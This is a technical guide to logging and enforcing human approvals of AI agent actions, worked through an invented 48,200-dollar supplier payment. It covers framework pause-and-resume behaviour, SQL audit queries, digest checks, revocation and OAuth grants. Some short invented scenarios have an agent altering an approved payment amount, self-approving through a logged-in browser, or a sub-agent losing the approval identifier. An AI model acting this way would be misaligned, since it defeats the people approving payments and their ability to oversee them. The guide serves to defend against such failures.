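Matching by time is no safer. The agent resumed work on apr-204 at 09:05:08, eight seconds after the approval. If Dana Reyes had approved apr-207 at 09:05:04, a program that paired each resumed run with the latest approval would have wrongly linked this run to apr-207.

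A request can also span several sessions, as apr-204 does:

```text
apr-204
  |
  +-- s-311 (agent)      Fri 17:42:00   requested
  |
  +-- c-902 (console)    Mon 09:01:20   shown
  |                      Mon 09:05:00   approved
  |
  +-- s-340 (agent)      Mon 09:05:08   resumed
  |                      Mon 09:05:11   executed
  |
  +-- payment gateway    Mon 09:05:12   outcome
```

Because every event carries the request identifier, one short query retrieves the history:

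```sql
SELECT occurred_at, event, session_id, written_by
FROM approval_events
WHERE request_id = 'apr-204'
ORDER BY occurred_at;
```

The gateway returns the idempotency key it received, and the log service finds the "executed" event with the same key and copies the request identifier from it. The gateway therefore doesn't need any information about approval requests.

If apr-204 had expired and the agent had requested approval for the payment again, the second request would need a new identifier and a field that points to the first. If it reused the old identifier, a reader would see one request that expired and was then approved.

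### Pausing and resuming step by step

For the invented case, the sequence from pause to resumption is:

1. The gate receives the payment call, creates apr-204 and writes the "requested" event.
2. The harness saves the run state, including the pending call and the identifier apr-204, and session s-311 ends.
3. The gate sends Dana Reyes a notification with a link that contains apr-204.
4. She opens the page and approves the request in c-902, and the gate writes the "approved" event.
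5. The gate tells the harness that apr-204 has a decision.
6. The harness loads the saved state, starts s-340, writes the "resumed" event and asks the gate what the decision on apr-204 was.

The harness logs the request before it saves the run so that a crash between the two steps can be detected. After such a crash, the log contains a request with no saved run, and a reader will notice that no "resumed" event follows the approval. If the harness saved the run first, a crash between the steps would leave a saved run waiting for an answer to a request that nobody can see.

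Frameworks supply different parts of this sequence. LangChain's LangGraph represents an agent as a graph of steps called nodes. A node pauses the agent by calling the `interrupt` function with the question for the approver. LangGraph then saves the state under a thread identifier and waits indefinitely. To continue, the application calls the agent again with the same identifier and an answer, which may be just "true". If the identifier is mistyped, LangGraph starts a new thread with an empty state and may not report an error.

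When a run resumes, LangGraph restarts the interrupted node from its first line. If that node files the approval request and then calls `interrupt`, it will file a second request on Monday, say apr-212, before it receives the answer to apr-204, and nobody will answer apr-212. LangChain recommends submitting the request in one node, saving its identifier, and pausing in a separate node.

Within a node, LangGraph matches answers to questions by position. If an update over the weekend added a new question before the payment question, LangGraph could apply Dana Reyes's "yes" to the new one. When parallel branches pause at the same time, the application can attach each answer to a specific interrupt's identifier.

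The `interrupt` function pauses the agent until it gets an answer. It creates no approval record, and the answer doesn't show who gave it unless the application adds a name. Recent versions can check that an answer has the expected form, such as a yes-or-no field with a note, but a correctly formed answer can still come from the wrong person. When another system handles the approval, LangChain recommends treating the answer only as a sign that the operator has come back. The agent then looks up the decision in the approval system and pauses again if it is still pending. Payments need this lookup because any program that can call the agent can send "true" as the answer.

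OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, leaves storage to the developer. When a run reaches a tool that needs approval, it stops and returns the pending calls with a run state that the application can save as text. The application later loads the text, marks each call as approved or rejected, and resumes the run from that state. The SDK has no central list of requests for looking up the run, so the application should store the text under the request identifier and record the decision elsewhere.

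Agno comes closer to an audit trail. In *Resolve a persistent AgentOS approval record*, a code example for its server product, a developer marks a tool as requiring approval, and the server creates a database record with its own identifier when the run pauses. A client program finds the record by the run identifier, marks it as approved, and continues the run without sending the decision again. The example stops with an error unless it finds exactly one pending approval for the run. If an agent makes several approval requests in one run, the client would need to select each record by its approval identifier instead.

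The example keeps approvals in the agent's own database, and the client fills in the approver's name itself, as "cookbook-admin". Both are weaknesses that a builder shouldn't copy. Agno does advise developers to authenticate callers and control who can resolve an approval.

Agno's "required" type suits a slow approval better than its "audit" type. In Agno's *Write an audit approval after an ephemeral HITL decision* (HITL stands for human in the loop), the server writes the "audit" record only after someone has decided, so a request that nobody answers would probably leave no record.

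Durable workflow systems were built for long waits. They save every completed step so that a program can continue after a crash, even weeks later. Diagrid's *How does the platform capture human-in-the-loop interventions for regulated workflows* describes a commercial product that pauses at a chosen step and adds the reviewer's identity, decision and time to the execution record as a signed step. This is the vendor's own description, but the design is good because the approver's identity is part of the record from the start. Diagrid acknowledges that the record doesn't establish whether the decision was sensible.

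In an AWS Step Functions callback, the workflow creates a token, passes it to the approval application, and waits until the application returns the token with a result. The token identifies the paused step but not the approver, so the application has to store apr-204 and the approver's name with the token.

| System | What it stores at the pause | What resumes the run | Separate approval record |
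|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | A snapshot of the agent's state | Thread identifier and an answer | No |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Nothing by itself; it returns a state for the application to save | The saved state | No |
| Agno, "required" type | The paused run and an approval record | Run and session identifiers, after someone resolves the approval | Yes, in the agent's database in the example |
| Diagrid | The workflow's full state | The reviewer's response | A signed step in the execution record |
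| AWS Step Functions | The workflow's execution history | Task token | No; the approval application must keep one |

These interfaces change often, so a builder should check the installed version. With any of the five, the approval gate still needs to write its own events to a store that the agent cannot change.

### Why saved run state cannot be the audit trail

Saved run state resembles a history, but in LangGraph it has no standard field for the approver, their authority or what the console showed them. According to LangChain's *Checkpointers*, LangGraph saves a snapshot after each step, with the state's values, the next step, the time, any pending interrupts and a pointer to the previous snapshot. An application can list all of a thread's snapshots in order.

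When someone edits saved state in LangGraph, it adds a new snapshot and keeps the old one, whereas some systems overwrite saved state as the run proceeds. But the runtime writes the snapshots, and any code with the same access can add one. The person making an edit can also choose which node it is attributed to, so a developer could insert an approval that appears to come from the approval step. The snapshot's metadata would mark it as an "update", but an investigator would have to know to look for that.

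In its fastest mode, LangGraph saves state only when a run finishes, fails or pauses for a person. Friday's pause would be saved, but if the power failed just after Monday's payment, LangGraph would have saved nothing that happened after the approval.

Deletion is the bigger problem for a reader in March. LangGraph's server keeps threads forever by default, but operators often set a time limit to save storage. LangChain lets them either delete the whole thread at that point or keep only its latest snapshot, which for apr-204 would be the state after the payment. The production example in AWS's guide to storing LangGraph state in DynamoDB uses a seven-day limit.

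A time-to-live (TTL) limit can even delete a request that is still pending. LangChain's configuration guide says that for whole-thread deletion, the clock starts when the server applies the limit and later activity doesn't restart it. LangChain's February 2026 support article, *How Thread TTL Works with the "Delete" Strategy*, says that activity does restart it. Suppose invoice-agent had used the same thread since 8 October with a 30-day limit. Under the configuration guide's rule, the server would have deleted the thread on Saturday 7 November, with apr-204 still waiting. Under the support article's rule, Friday's activity would have postponed the deletion to 6 December. A company that relies on long pauses should test which rule its version follows.

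After such a deletion, the application may not report an error. In a tutorial by the database company Aerospike, a thread's saved state expired, and the tutorial's program then invoked LangGraph with the same thread identifier. LangGraph started a new session without the earlier messages, and the number of stored messages fell from four to two. The program had already confirmed that the saved state was gone. An application should also check whether the state still exists before it resumes a run.

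According to the support article, LangChain's tracing service stores debugging traces separately from threads, so the traces remain after a thread expires. They could help an investigator, but they have their own deletion schedule.

Saved state and the audit trail should therefore be stored separately, with the request identifier in both. On resuming, the harness reads the identifier, apr-204, from the saved state and gets the decision from the approval system. If the saved state is lost, the trail still shows that someone approved a payment and that no run resumed to make it.

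### When the work crosses organisations

The payment in the invented example stays within one company until it reaches the gateway. Other agents pass work to agents at other organisations, so one organisation may wait for a person's decision while another carries out the action. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a user who asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. To find out which agent made the mistake, somebody has to join the records of three organisations.

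Two widely used protocols include a way to wait for a person's input. The November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to outside tools, lets a tool's server ask the user for information during a call. An experimental feature also lets a long job run as a task with its own identifier, and the task's status changes to "input_required" while the server waits. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for agents that delegate work to each other, has a similar status, and the answer must include the waiting task's identifier.

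Both protocols group the messages about a task, but they don't by themselves establish who answered, because the reply comes from a client program. Different organisations could also use the same task identifier. If invoice-agent had asked a bank's agent to make the payment, the company's log would therefore need an entry linking apr-204 to both the bank's name and the bank's task identifier.

Tracing is a more general way to link a request to a later decision. OpenTelemetry, an open-source tracing toolkit, uses the W3C Trace Context web standard, which adds a header to each HTTP request with a trace identifier and the identifier of the operation that sent it. Every service that forwards the header becomes part of the same trace. If an agent requests approval on Friday and the decision comes on Monday, Monday's session normally starts a new trace. The harness can save Friday's trace identifier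 with the run state so that OpenTelemetry can link Monday's trace to it. However, operators often keep only a sample of their traces, so an audit trail shouldn't depend on them.

Trace Context would need extending to cover identity, delegation and permissions, according to Kühlewind and Birkholz. In their proposed architecture, requests between the user's software, the agent and the outside service carry a shared "audit context", which links the records that each of them writes. There are four record types:

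- Interaction records cover prompts, approvals and refusals.
- Action records cover calls, at the point where they take effect.
- Delegation records cover authority that one agent passes to another.
- Authorization transition records cover changes in what an agent may do.

Every record has a trace identifier for the whole workflow and a parent identifier for the event that led to it. These identifiers could be sent in new request headers, such as Audit-Trace-ID and Audit-Parent-ID, or inside the access token that the agent presents to a service. Tokens normally last for minutes or hours, so if a request is made on Friday and decided on Monday, Monday's token would have to repeat the identifiers from Friday's.

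The draft's sample calendar records show why a shared trace identifier isn't enough to link an approval to an action. The agent creates the event at 10:00, and the user approves at 10:02. The two records have the same trace identifier but different parents. They are meant as separate examples, but a reader who found them in a real log could not tell whether the approval covered that action. A request identifier in both records would show whether it did.

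Shared identifiers also pose a privacy risk, because an organisation that receives the audit context can learn roughly how large the workflow is, how it is structured and who took part earlier. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting identifiers so that only particular auditors can read them, or using a different one for each service. The invented company has a small leak of this kind, because its idempotency key, "apr-204-payment", reveals its internal numbering to the gateway. A random key, matched to apr-204 only in the company's log, would avoid that.

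The architecture's stated limits are that it can't help if an outside service refuses to record what happened or if all the parties collude. It is meant for checking events afterwards and does not cover live enforcement.

It is not close to becoming a standard either. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF for a session to form a working group, with Birkholz and Pam Dingle as fellow proponents. The group would have defined a common format for audit records and ways to carry the context in web requests and access tokens. The request was marked "declined" on 6 July 2026, with no reason given in its public history. The IETF scheduled five other sessions of the same type for its meeting that month. No charter appears to have followed, and the September revision of the architecture is still an individual draft. For now, companies that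 need to link records across organisations will have to agree on identifiers in their contracts.

### Finding broken links

Four faults cause most broken joins, and a query can detect each one. The queries below use PostgreSQL and assume that the company loads a copy of its log into a table called `approval_events`, with one column per field. The company could run them each morning with the reconciliation.

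An **orphaned request** is one whose deadline has passed with no approval, rejection, expiry or withdrawal in the log. The notification may have gone to someone who had left the company, or the program that records expiries may have stopped.

```sql
SELECT r.request_id, r.session_id, r.expires_at
FROM approval_events r
WHERE r.event = 'requested'
  AND r.expires_at < now()
  AND NOT EXISTS (
    SELECT 1 FROM approval_events d
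    WHERE d.request_id = r.request_id
      AND d.event IN ('approved', 'rejected',
                      'expired', 'withdrawn'));
```

A LangGraph node that restarts and files its request twice leaves an orphan that this query misses if the expiry program is working, because the extra request expires normally. It can be found sooner by its digest. Two requests with the same effect-setting arguments, including the invoice number, are rarely intentional:

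```sql
SELECT argument_digest,
       array_agg(request_id ORDER BY occurred_at) AS requests
FROM approval_events
WHERE event = 'requested'
GROUP BY argument_digest
HAVING count(*) > 1;
```

In the example above, the result would list apr-204 and apr-212 together. It will also include requests that an agent refiles after they lapse and requests created when a developer replays an old run, since LangGraph always triggers interrupts again during a replay. Developers should replay runs on a test system, where a stray request can't reach a real approver.

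An approval may carry an identifier that matches no earlier request in the log. The "requested" entry may have failed to save, which can happen in Fruxon because it logs requests on a best-effort basis, or the approval may be forged.

```sql
SELECT d.request_id, d.event, d.session_id, d.occurred_at
FROM approval_events d
WHERE d.event IN ('approved', 'rejected')
  AND NOT EXISTS (
    SELECT 1 FROM approval_events r
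    WHERE r.request_id = d.request_id
      AND r.event = 'requested'
      AND r.occurred_at <= d.occurred_at);
```

The query also returns decisions with no request identifier. Comparing the two times is safe here because the approval gate writes both entries using one clock.

**Reused session identifiers.** A harness that numbers its sessions may restart from 1 after a reinstallation, so a second s-311 appears months after the first. A harness may also resume work on Monday under Friday's identifier, as it would if it logged Agno's session identifier. In both cases, the log seems to show one session lasting far longer than it could have.

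```sql
SELECT session_id,
       min(occurred_at) AS first_event,
       max(occurred_at) AS last_event
FROM approval_events
WHERE session_id IS NOT NULL
GROUP BY session_id
HAVING max(occurred_at) - min(occurred_at) > interval '12 hours'
    OR count(DISTINCT agent_id) > 1;
```

The 12-hour limit is an assumption, and each company should set it just above its longest real session. If the harness had resumed apr-204 under s-311, the query would show a session of more than 63 hours. The last condition detects two agents that share an identifier within a day. Long random identifiers prevent accidental reuse, though they are harder to read aloud over the phone.

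The request identifier can be lost when an agent hands part of its work to another agent, called a sub-agent. Suppose invoice-agent passes the approved payment to a sub-agent with only the instruction "pay the approved invoice". The sub-agent runs in its own session, and its harness has no request identifier to log, so the trail can't show that the payment is legitimate.

```sql
SELECT e.event_id, e.request_id, e.session_id,
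       e.tool, e.idempotency_key
FROM approval_events e
WHERE e.event = 'executed'
  AND NOT EXISTS (
    SELECT 1 FROM approval_events a
    WHERE a.request_id = e.request_id
      AND a.event = 'approved'
      AND a.argument_digest = e.argument_digest
      AND a.occurred_at <= e.occurred_at);
```

Because the query compares digests, it also finds a sub-agent that attached the identifier of another approved request. It will also flag payments made under a batch approval, unless the log has a digest for each item in the batch. An investigator can search for an approval with the same digest as the unlinked payment, but a match is only a lead because another request might have had identical arguments.

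The harness should pass the request identifier to the sub-agent as a separate setting, outside the prompt, so the model can't drop or alter it. LangGraph similarly labels a sub-agent's snapshots with the node that called it, but the label has no meaning outside LangGraph. The log service can also reject any "executed" event that lacks a request identifier. In the invented company, the harness waits for the log service's confirmation before it sends a payment, so a sub-agent that uses the same harness and has lost the identifier can't pay anyone until someone fixes the fault.

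## Checking the approval before the action runs

When session s-340 starts on Monday at 09:05:08, it has a saved payment call, the identifier apr-204 and a way to look up Dana Reyes's decision. Before it pays, it should check whether the call, the supplier's details or the approver's right to decide changed over the weekend. If this check finds a problem, the supplier waits a little longer, but the next morning's reconciliation would find it only after the money had gone.

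### The procedure on resumption

The approval gate should go through these steps in order:

1. Read the decision on apr-204 from the log service. A message from the agent doesn't count, and neither does a "true" passed to the resumed run.
2. Check that the approver logged in by an accepted method, had the authority to approve this payment, and did not request it.
3. Recompute the argument digest from the call that is about to go out, and compare it with the approved digest. Compare the tool's name and address too.
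4. Check that the approval has not expired and that nobody has revoked it.
5. Check that the facts behind the decision still hold, such as the supplier's bank details.
6. Claim the approval so that no other process can use it.
7. Record the "executed" event, send the payment with its idempotency key, and record the outcome.

The claim comes after the checks because otherwise a failed check would use up the approval even though no payment was made. When a check fails, the gate writes a "rejected" event that records which rule failed, and the agent has to file a new request.

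These checks don't help if the agent can bypass the gate. *A SCITT Profile for Pre-Execution AI Action Authorization Records* (Munoz, 2026) describes two ways to run Keel's product. (SCITT is an IETF framework for signed statements that outsiders can verify.) On the managed path, Keel's software sends the request itself and refuses if the content differs from what it authorised. In decision-only mode, the caller gets a decision and sends the request with its own credential, so the software can record only what the caller reports. Payments need the managed path. In the invented company, the harness sends the payment through the gate, which adds the gateway's credential only after every check has passed.

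The gate has to check that the approver is neither the agent nor the person the agent acts for. Invoice-agent filed apr-204, but if Dana Reyes told it to, she approved her own request. An agent that can operate a browser might also click "approve" in a window where she is logged in. Asking for her passkey again at each large payment prevents this, provided the passkey requires a touch or a fingerprint.

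The reviewer's name can easily be left out of the permanent record. Elastic's *From recommendation to remediation in 4 stages*, a guide to approval steps in the company's workflow software, recommends recording who decided. But in its sample workflow, the comments saved to the incident case contain the reviewer's notes and no name. A sample Slack message prints those notes after "Approved by", where a reader would expect a name.

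**Expiry.** The 72-hour limit on apr-204 sets the latest time for a decision, but not how long the approval remains usable if, say, the harness is down until Tuesday. The simplest rule is to use the same deadline for the decision and the payment, so the payment must start by 17:42 on Monday. A company that wants approvals to expire sooner can add a separate expiry time to the "approved" event.

Builders should check what their software does by default when nobody responds to an approval request. In Elastic's product, a step that waits for a person has no time limit of its own. A separate setting limits the length of the whole run, including the wait, and Elastic's sample sets it to 30 minutes. Elastic warns against ever treating silence as approval.

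**Revocation.** Dana Reyes may change her mind, or the company may disable her account because someone stole her laptop. If she cancels the approval, the existing "withdrawn" event can record that. For account changes, Kasselman and colleagues suggest the Shared Signals Framework, a standard way for systems to notify each other of events such as an ended session or a disabled user. A system that receives such a notice must stop relying on any stored decision it affects. The gate should therefore check for revocations immediately before the claim, even if it checked when the run resumed.

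### When the amount becomes 48,250 dollars

The following four failures are invented variations on apr-204. In the first, the model rewrites the payment call after the run resumes and adds a 50-dollar late fee it found on the invoice.

```text
Mon 09:05:00  approved  48,200 USD  7d1e…c09b  dana.reyes
Mon 09:05:08  resumed   s-340
Mon 09:05:09  rejected  48,250 USD  41fa…7e30  rule: argument-match
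```

The digest comparison catches the change. The authority check would have missed it, since both amounts are below Dana Reyes's limit of 50,000 dollars. The agent then has to file a new request, either for 48,250 dollars with a reference to apr-204, or for the original amount if someone tells it to pay that instead.

Allowing a small difference between the approved action and the one about to run is reasonable if the approver agreed to it, for example by approving "up to 48,500 dollars", and the "approved" event records the limit. If the tolerance were hidden in the gate's settings, the company would regularly pay a different amount from the one people approved.

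### When the supplier's bank details change on Sunday

On Sunday afternoon, someone changes the supplier's account number in the company's database. The payment call and the page Dana Reyes sees on Monday still contain Friday's account number.

```text
Fri 17:42:00  requested  ACCT-EXAMPLE-0193  supplier record: version 8
Mon 09:05:00  approved   7d1e…c09b          dana.reyes
Mon 09:05:08  resumed    s-340
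Mon 09:05:09  rejected   rule: facts-current  supplier record: version 9
```

The digests match here because nobody changed the call. The check on the facts finds the problem, but only because the "requested" event recorded which version of the supplier's record the agent had used. The record of apr-204 given earlier does not include this field. An investigator can also use the version number to find the entry in the database's history that shows who changed the supplier's record.

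A change to the supplier's phone number would also raise the version number and block the payment unnecessarily. Storing a digest of only the bank details avoids this. The console should run the same comparison when it opens the page, so that the approver learns of any change before deciding.

A late change of bank details may be genuine, but it is also a common sign of invoice fraud, so a person rather than the agent should call the supplier on a number the company had before Sunday. If the change is genuine, the agent files a new request with the new account.

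The result would have been worse if the payment tool had accepted a supplier number and then looked up the account. Friday's and Monday's calls would have been identical, the digest would have matched, and the money would have gone to an account that Dana Reyes never saw. Approved arguments should contain the values that take effect, not references to data that someone can change later.

### When two approvers disagree

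Suppose the company sends the request to two people, and either can decide. Dana Reyes approves it, and 0.4 seconds later Sam Ortiz, who has noticed that the goods never arrived, rejects it.

```text
Mon 09:05:00.000  approved  c-902  dana.reyes
Mon 09:05:00.400  rejected  c-903  sam.ortiz
Mon 09:05:08.000  resumed   s-340
```

The log should include both the approval and the rejection. The company also needs a rule for which one takes effect. Usually the first decision wins, but then a gap of less than half a second would determine whether a payment of 48,200 dollars goes out. For payments, it is safer to let a rejection win if it arrives any time before the payment starts. The result is then the same whichever click arrived first, so small differences between clocks don't matter. For an urgent action, such as blocking a stolen card, it may be better to let the first decision win.

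Software can get this wrong if it reads the status, finds "approved", and changes it in a separate step, because the rejection may arrive in between. The gate has to test and change the status in a single operation, known as an atomic state change. In PostgreSQL, the claim in step 6 could look like this:

```sql
UPDATE approval_status
SET status = 'executing', claimed_by = 's-340'
WHERE request_id = 'apr-204'
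  AND status = 'approved'
  AND expires_at > now();
```

The database returns the number of rows it changed. If it changed one row, s-340 may pay. If it changed none, s-340 may not pay, because someone has rejected the request, the deadline has passed or another process has claimed it. If two processes run the command together, PostgreSQL at its default settings makes the second wait and then tests the conditions again, so only one succeeds. In the same way, an approval changes only a "pending" request, and a rejection changes only a "pending" or "approved" one.

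In this case the claim changes no rows and the payment doesn't go out. The two approvers then need to discuss it, and if they agree to pay, the payment needs a new request. If Sam Ortiz had clicked after the claim, the console should have shown him that the payment was already under way, since he might still have had time to ask the gateway to cancel it.

The status table only prevents two processes from acting on one decision. It doesn't replace the log, because an administrator of the payment system can edit a row to read "approved". Step 1 therefore takes the decision from the log service.

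### When the process crashes after paying

Session s-340 sends the payment, and its server fails before the reply arrives. A new session, s-341, resumes the saved run two minutes later. It cannot determine whether the gateway received the payment, and a network fault has delayed the gateway's report.

```text
Mon 09:05:11  executed  s-340  apr-204-payment
Mon 09:07:30  resumed   s-341
Mon 09:07:33  executed  s-341  apr-204-payment  second attempt
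Mon 09:07:34  outcome   gateway  accepted at 09:05:12  gw-example-5519
```

The status is already "executing", so s-341 can't make a normal claim. The gate instead starts a recovery procedure, which first looks for an outcome with the same idempotency key. It finds none, so it lets s-341 resend the identical call with that key. The gateway returns the original result without paying again. The outcome's time of 09:05:12 shows that the first attempt succeeded.

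The only repair needed is to mark the request as complete. The morning reconciliation should treat the two attempts as one because they share a key. Otherwise it will report an "executed" event with no matching payment.

The key protects the company only if the gate creates it once, before the first attempt, and stores it with the request. If each session generated its own key, the gateway would treat the attempts as two separate payments and make both. Gateways may also delete keys after a time, so a builder should check how long they last before allowing a retry the next day.

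The argument digest should exclude the idempotency key. Munoz removes idempotency keys, timestamps and trace identifiers from a request before hashing it, so that the digest stays the same across retries.

Many tools, including most ways of sending email, have no equivalent of an idempotency key. After a crash, the harness must risk either doing the action twice or not doing it at all. A person should check the outside system's records, such as the mail server's log, and decide whether to retry.

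### A confirmation is not a grant

All these checks rely on the company's own records. The payment gateway receives a valid credential and an amount, and cannot check whether Dana Reyes approved the action.

An authorisation server can supply evidence of the approval. Under OAuth, the standard that lets one program use another service on a person's behalf, the server issues an access token, and the service verifies the token before it acts. The AIMS draft by Kasselman and colleagues distinguishes a confirmation in the agent's interface from an authorisation grant, although the two look the same to the person clicking. Services can check a grant without trusting the agent, but a confirmation is only an event that the agent's software reports. Under the draft, the agent must not treat the confirmation alone as sufficient. It should first convert the confirmation into a grant, and the server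 makes the final decision.

An ordinary token is still too broad for apr-204. It may show that invoice-agent is allowed to make payments, but the agent can typically use it for many of them. Kasselman and colleagues also describe transaction tokens, which carry details such as the amount and become invalid if anyone changes those details. These tokens are short-lived and meant for passing a request between a service's internal components.

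#### Approving on another device

For the conversion, the AIMS draft suggests CIBA, short for Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, give examples such as a bank teller who needs to identify a customer, or a shopper who approves a till payment by phone. For apr-204 it would work as follows:

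1. The gate contacts the authorisation server, identifies Dana Reyes and includes a short message, such as "apr-204".
2. The server replies with an identifier for this request and the number of seconds it will remain valid.
3. The server contacts her phone. She logs in there, checks that the message matches the one on her console, and approves.
4. The gate collects the access token. It can ask the server repeatedly (by default at least five seconds apart), wait for a notification before collecting the token, or have the server deliver it.

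The gate can exchange the identifier for a token only once. But the token may work repeatedly until it expires, so CIBA doesn't remove the need to claim the approval.

Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that CIBA fits poorly when an agent needs confirmation partway through a task. CIBA is designed for clients that know from the start that they need the user's approval, but an agent may learn this only when a service refuses its request. They say this may need further design work.

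A CIBA request can expire before a slow approval is decided. According to Ping Identity's *PingOne Platform APIs*, a request in that product lasts 120 seconds by default and 300 at most, while apr-204 is open for 72 hours. The message is also limited to eight characters, enough for "apr-204" but not "48200-USD", so the phone may not show what the person is approving. IBM's version accepts a structured description of the permission, which could contain the amount and the account.

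The gate can work within the time limit by leaving the request in the console all weekend and starting CIBA with the authorisation server only when Dana Reyes clicks "approve" on Monday. She then has two minutes to confirm on her phone, and the gate stores the grant's identifier in the "approved" event.

Newer proposals deal with the first problem by letting the service ask for approval. One is the draft *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues, 2026), which shares three of its four authors with AIMS. In this draft, the payment service answers the agent's request with a challenge, which is a signed description of the payment. The agent passes the challenge unaltered to the authorisation server, which obtains approval and issues a token for that payment alone. Any description the agent adds is only advisory, and the approver can be someone other than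 the agent's user. The challenge and the token contain the same transaction identifier, which the company could store with apr-204.

The draft's sample challenge, for a payment of 5,000 pounds, expires after five minutes. If people might not answer until after a weekend, a service would have to set a longer limit or issue a new challenge on Monday.

#### When a plain confirmation is enough

Many companies have no authorisation server that could issue such a grant, or they use a payment gateway that accepts only an API key, a fixed secret that identifies the caller. Kasselman and colleagues call such keys an "antipattern" for agents. But a small firm is unlikely to get its bank's software changed, and a grant that no service verifies adds little to the company's own log.

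A plain confirmation is defensible there if the approver logs in to an application that the agent can't operate and the gate alone holds the API key, so the agent has no other way to pay. The company still has to trust its own gate, and it can't give the supplier or a court independent proof of the approval. The record should show this by leaving the grant field empty and naming the method as a console confirmation. Even a terminal prompt is adequate for a developer who approves commands on their own laptop, because the developer owns whatever the command could damage.

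### Pairing an authorisation with a closure record

A grant shows what the agent was allowed to do, but not what it did. IETF's *Authorization use cases* (2026), an Internet-Draft, similarly distinguishes "grant layer authority" from "execution layer evidence".

Munoz proposes pairing each Permit, signed before the action, with a Closure Record signed afterwards. The Closure Record contains hashes of the request as sent, the response received, and the response passed on to the client, along with the status and times. Anyone checking the pair must confirm that the request hashes in both records match. Both of Munoz's drafts are an individual vendor's proposals, and the IETF has not endorsed them.

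The pairing is a good idea because it makes an unfinished action visible, but Keel's version proves less than it appears to. In the May version of the second draft, Munoz called a mismatch between the hashes the "approved-but-modified" tampering signature. According to the July revision, however, Keel's software copies the second hash from the first instead of recomputing it from the request. The hashes in a genuine pair are therefore always equal, and a mismatch can show only that someone replaced or altered one of the records. The real comparison happens just before sending and leaves no signed record of its own.

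Closure Records can also be missing. The draft requires one for each permitted request, but Keel's software does not guarantee one, and its later clean-up leaves some unfinished requests open without flagging them. Munoz lists this as work in progress.

For apr-204, the "executed" and "outcome" events together do the work of a closure record. The software should compute the digest in the "executed" event afresh from the outgoing call. The gateway's outcome is stronger evidence still. A query can find actions that nobody closed:

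```sql
SELECT e.request_id, e.idempotency_key, e.occurred_at
FROM approval_events e
WHERE e.event = 'executed'
  AND e.occurred_at < now() - interval '15 minutes'
  AND NOT EXISTS (
    SELECT 1 FROM approval_events o
    WHERE o.event = 'outcome'
      AND o.idempotency_key = e.idempotency_key);
```

The 15 minutes are an assumption and should exceed the gateway's normal delay in reporting.

### Edited, batch and standing approvals

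Comparing digests is simple when one person approves one unchanged action. Other kinds of approval need extra records, or the gate will have nothing to compare.

If Dana Reyes corrects the amount from 48,200 to 48,150 dollars before approving, the saved run state still contains the old amount. The harness has to take the new arguments from the "edited" event when it resumes, or the digest check will block the payment. The policy also has to run again on the new values, since an edit could raise the amount above her limit. Reyes is now both the author and the approver of the new figure, which is harmless for a small reduction, but a changed account number should go to a second person for approval.

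A batch approval covers a fixed list of actions. Suppose request apr-220 contains 40 supplier payments of 5,300 dollars each. One digest of the whole list would prove what Dana Reyes approved, but the gate needs a digest for each item to check the payments individually. Each item also needs a number, because two identical payments have the same digest and approval of one item must not authorize both. Each item gets its own claim, idempotency key, "executed" event and outcome, so if item 17 fails, the harness can retry it without affecting the others.

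The record should also state whether the approver's limit applied to each payment or to the total. Every payment in apr-220 is far below the 50,000-dollar limit, but the total is 212,000 dollars, so a later reader needs this information to tell whether the approval was valid.

A standing approval allows future actions that meet certain conditions. No digest can exist yet, so the approval has to record the conditions in a form that software can test:

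```json
{
  "event": "approved",
  "request_id": "apr-230",
  "approval_type": "standing",
  "conditions": {
    "tool": "payments.create",
    "payee_account": "ACCT-EXAMPLE-0193",
    "currency": "USD",
    "max_per_payment": 2000,
    "max_total": 10000
  },
  "valid_until": "2026-12-31T23:59:59.000Z"
}
```

Each payment under apr-230 should still get its own request identifier and its own "approved" event, which names apr-230 as the rule that allowed it and includes the payment's digest. Every later check then works as it does for apr-204. The gate must check and update the running total in one atomic step, as it does with the status. If $2,000 remains and two $1,500 payments arrive together, a gate that reads and updates the total in separate steps could allow both.

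Some proposals express standing approvals in ordinary language. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) describes "missions", in which an agent writes down what it intends to do and the user approves the text. A server acting for the user then logs each later request and judges whether it fits the mission. A hash of the mission proves which text the user approved, but it can't show whether a particular payment fits a mission such as "keep our suppliers paid on time", because careful readers could disagree. The log therefore needs to record each judgement, the reason for it, and whether a person or a model made it.

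Munoz takes the opposite approach to delegated authority, requiring fixed rules to test whether a later permission is no broader than the one it came from. Anyone with the rules and the records can repeat the test, though Keel's published rules currently cover only some of the fields its software enforces. For payments, fixed rules are the better choice, and any request they can't resolve should go back to a person.

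## Retention, personal data and legal duties

After the payment for apr-204 goes out, the company has to decide how long to keep the record, who may read it, and what to do if someone asks for their data to be deleted. Legal rules cover some of these decisions, but less fully than sellers of logging tools tend to suggest.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act imposes its logging duties on high-risk systems, which are AI systems with a use listed in the Act's Annex III and AI systems in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, under Annex I. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* gives examples from Annex III, including agents that score credit applications, filter CVs or triage emergency calls. The article was written by the developer of a tool that signs agent logs, and its claim that the reader's agent is "probably high-risk" is true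 only if the agent does this kind of work. Annex III doesn't list paying suppliers or most coding or office work, so the Act probably imposes no logging duty on the invented company in the apr-204 example. Article 6(3) also exempts some listed systems that don't materially influence a decision, although an agent that acts on its own results would rarely qualify.

For a system that is high-risk, four articles matter:

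- **Article 12** requires the system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime.
- **Article 14** requires a design that lets people oversee the system. They must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregard its output and stop it.
- **Article 19** requires the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
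- **Article 26** requires the deployer, which uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the competence and authority for it, and to keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

The retention period must be at least six months and suit the system's purpose, though other laws, especially on data protection, can set a different period.

Article 12 doesn't require an approval record or tamper-evidence. Its text, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, gives three purposes for the logs: spotting risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its release, and helping deployers monitor its operation. It lists required fields only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Those fields include the identity of the people who verified a match, but not what they decided.

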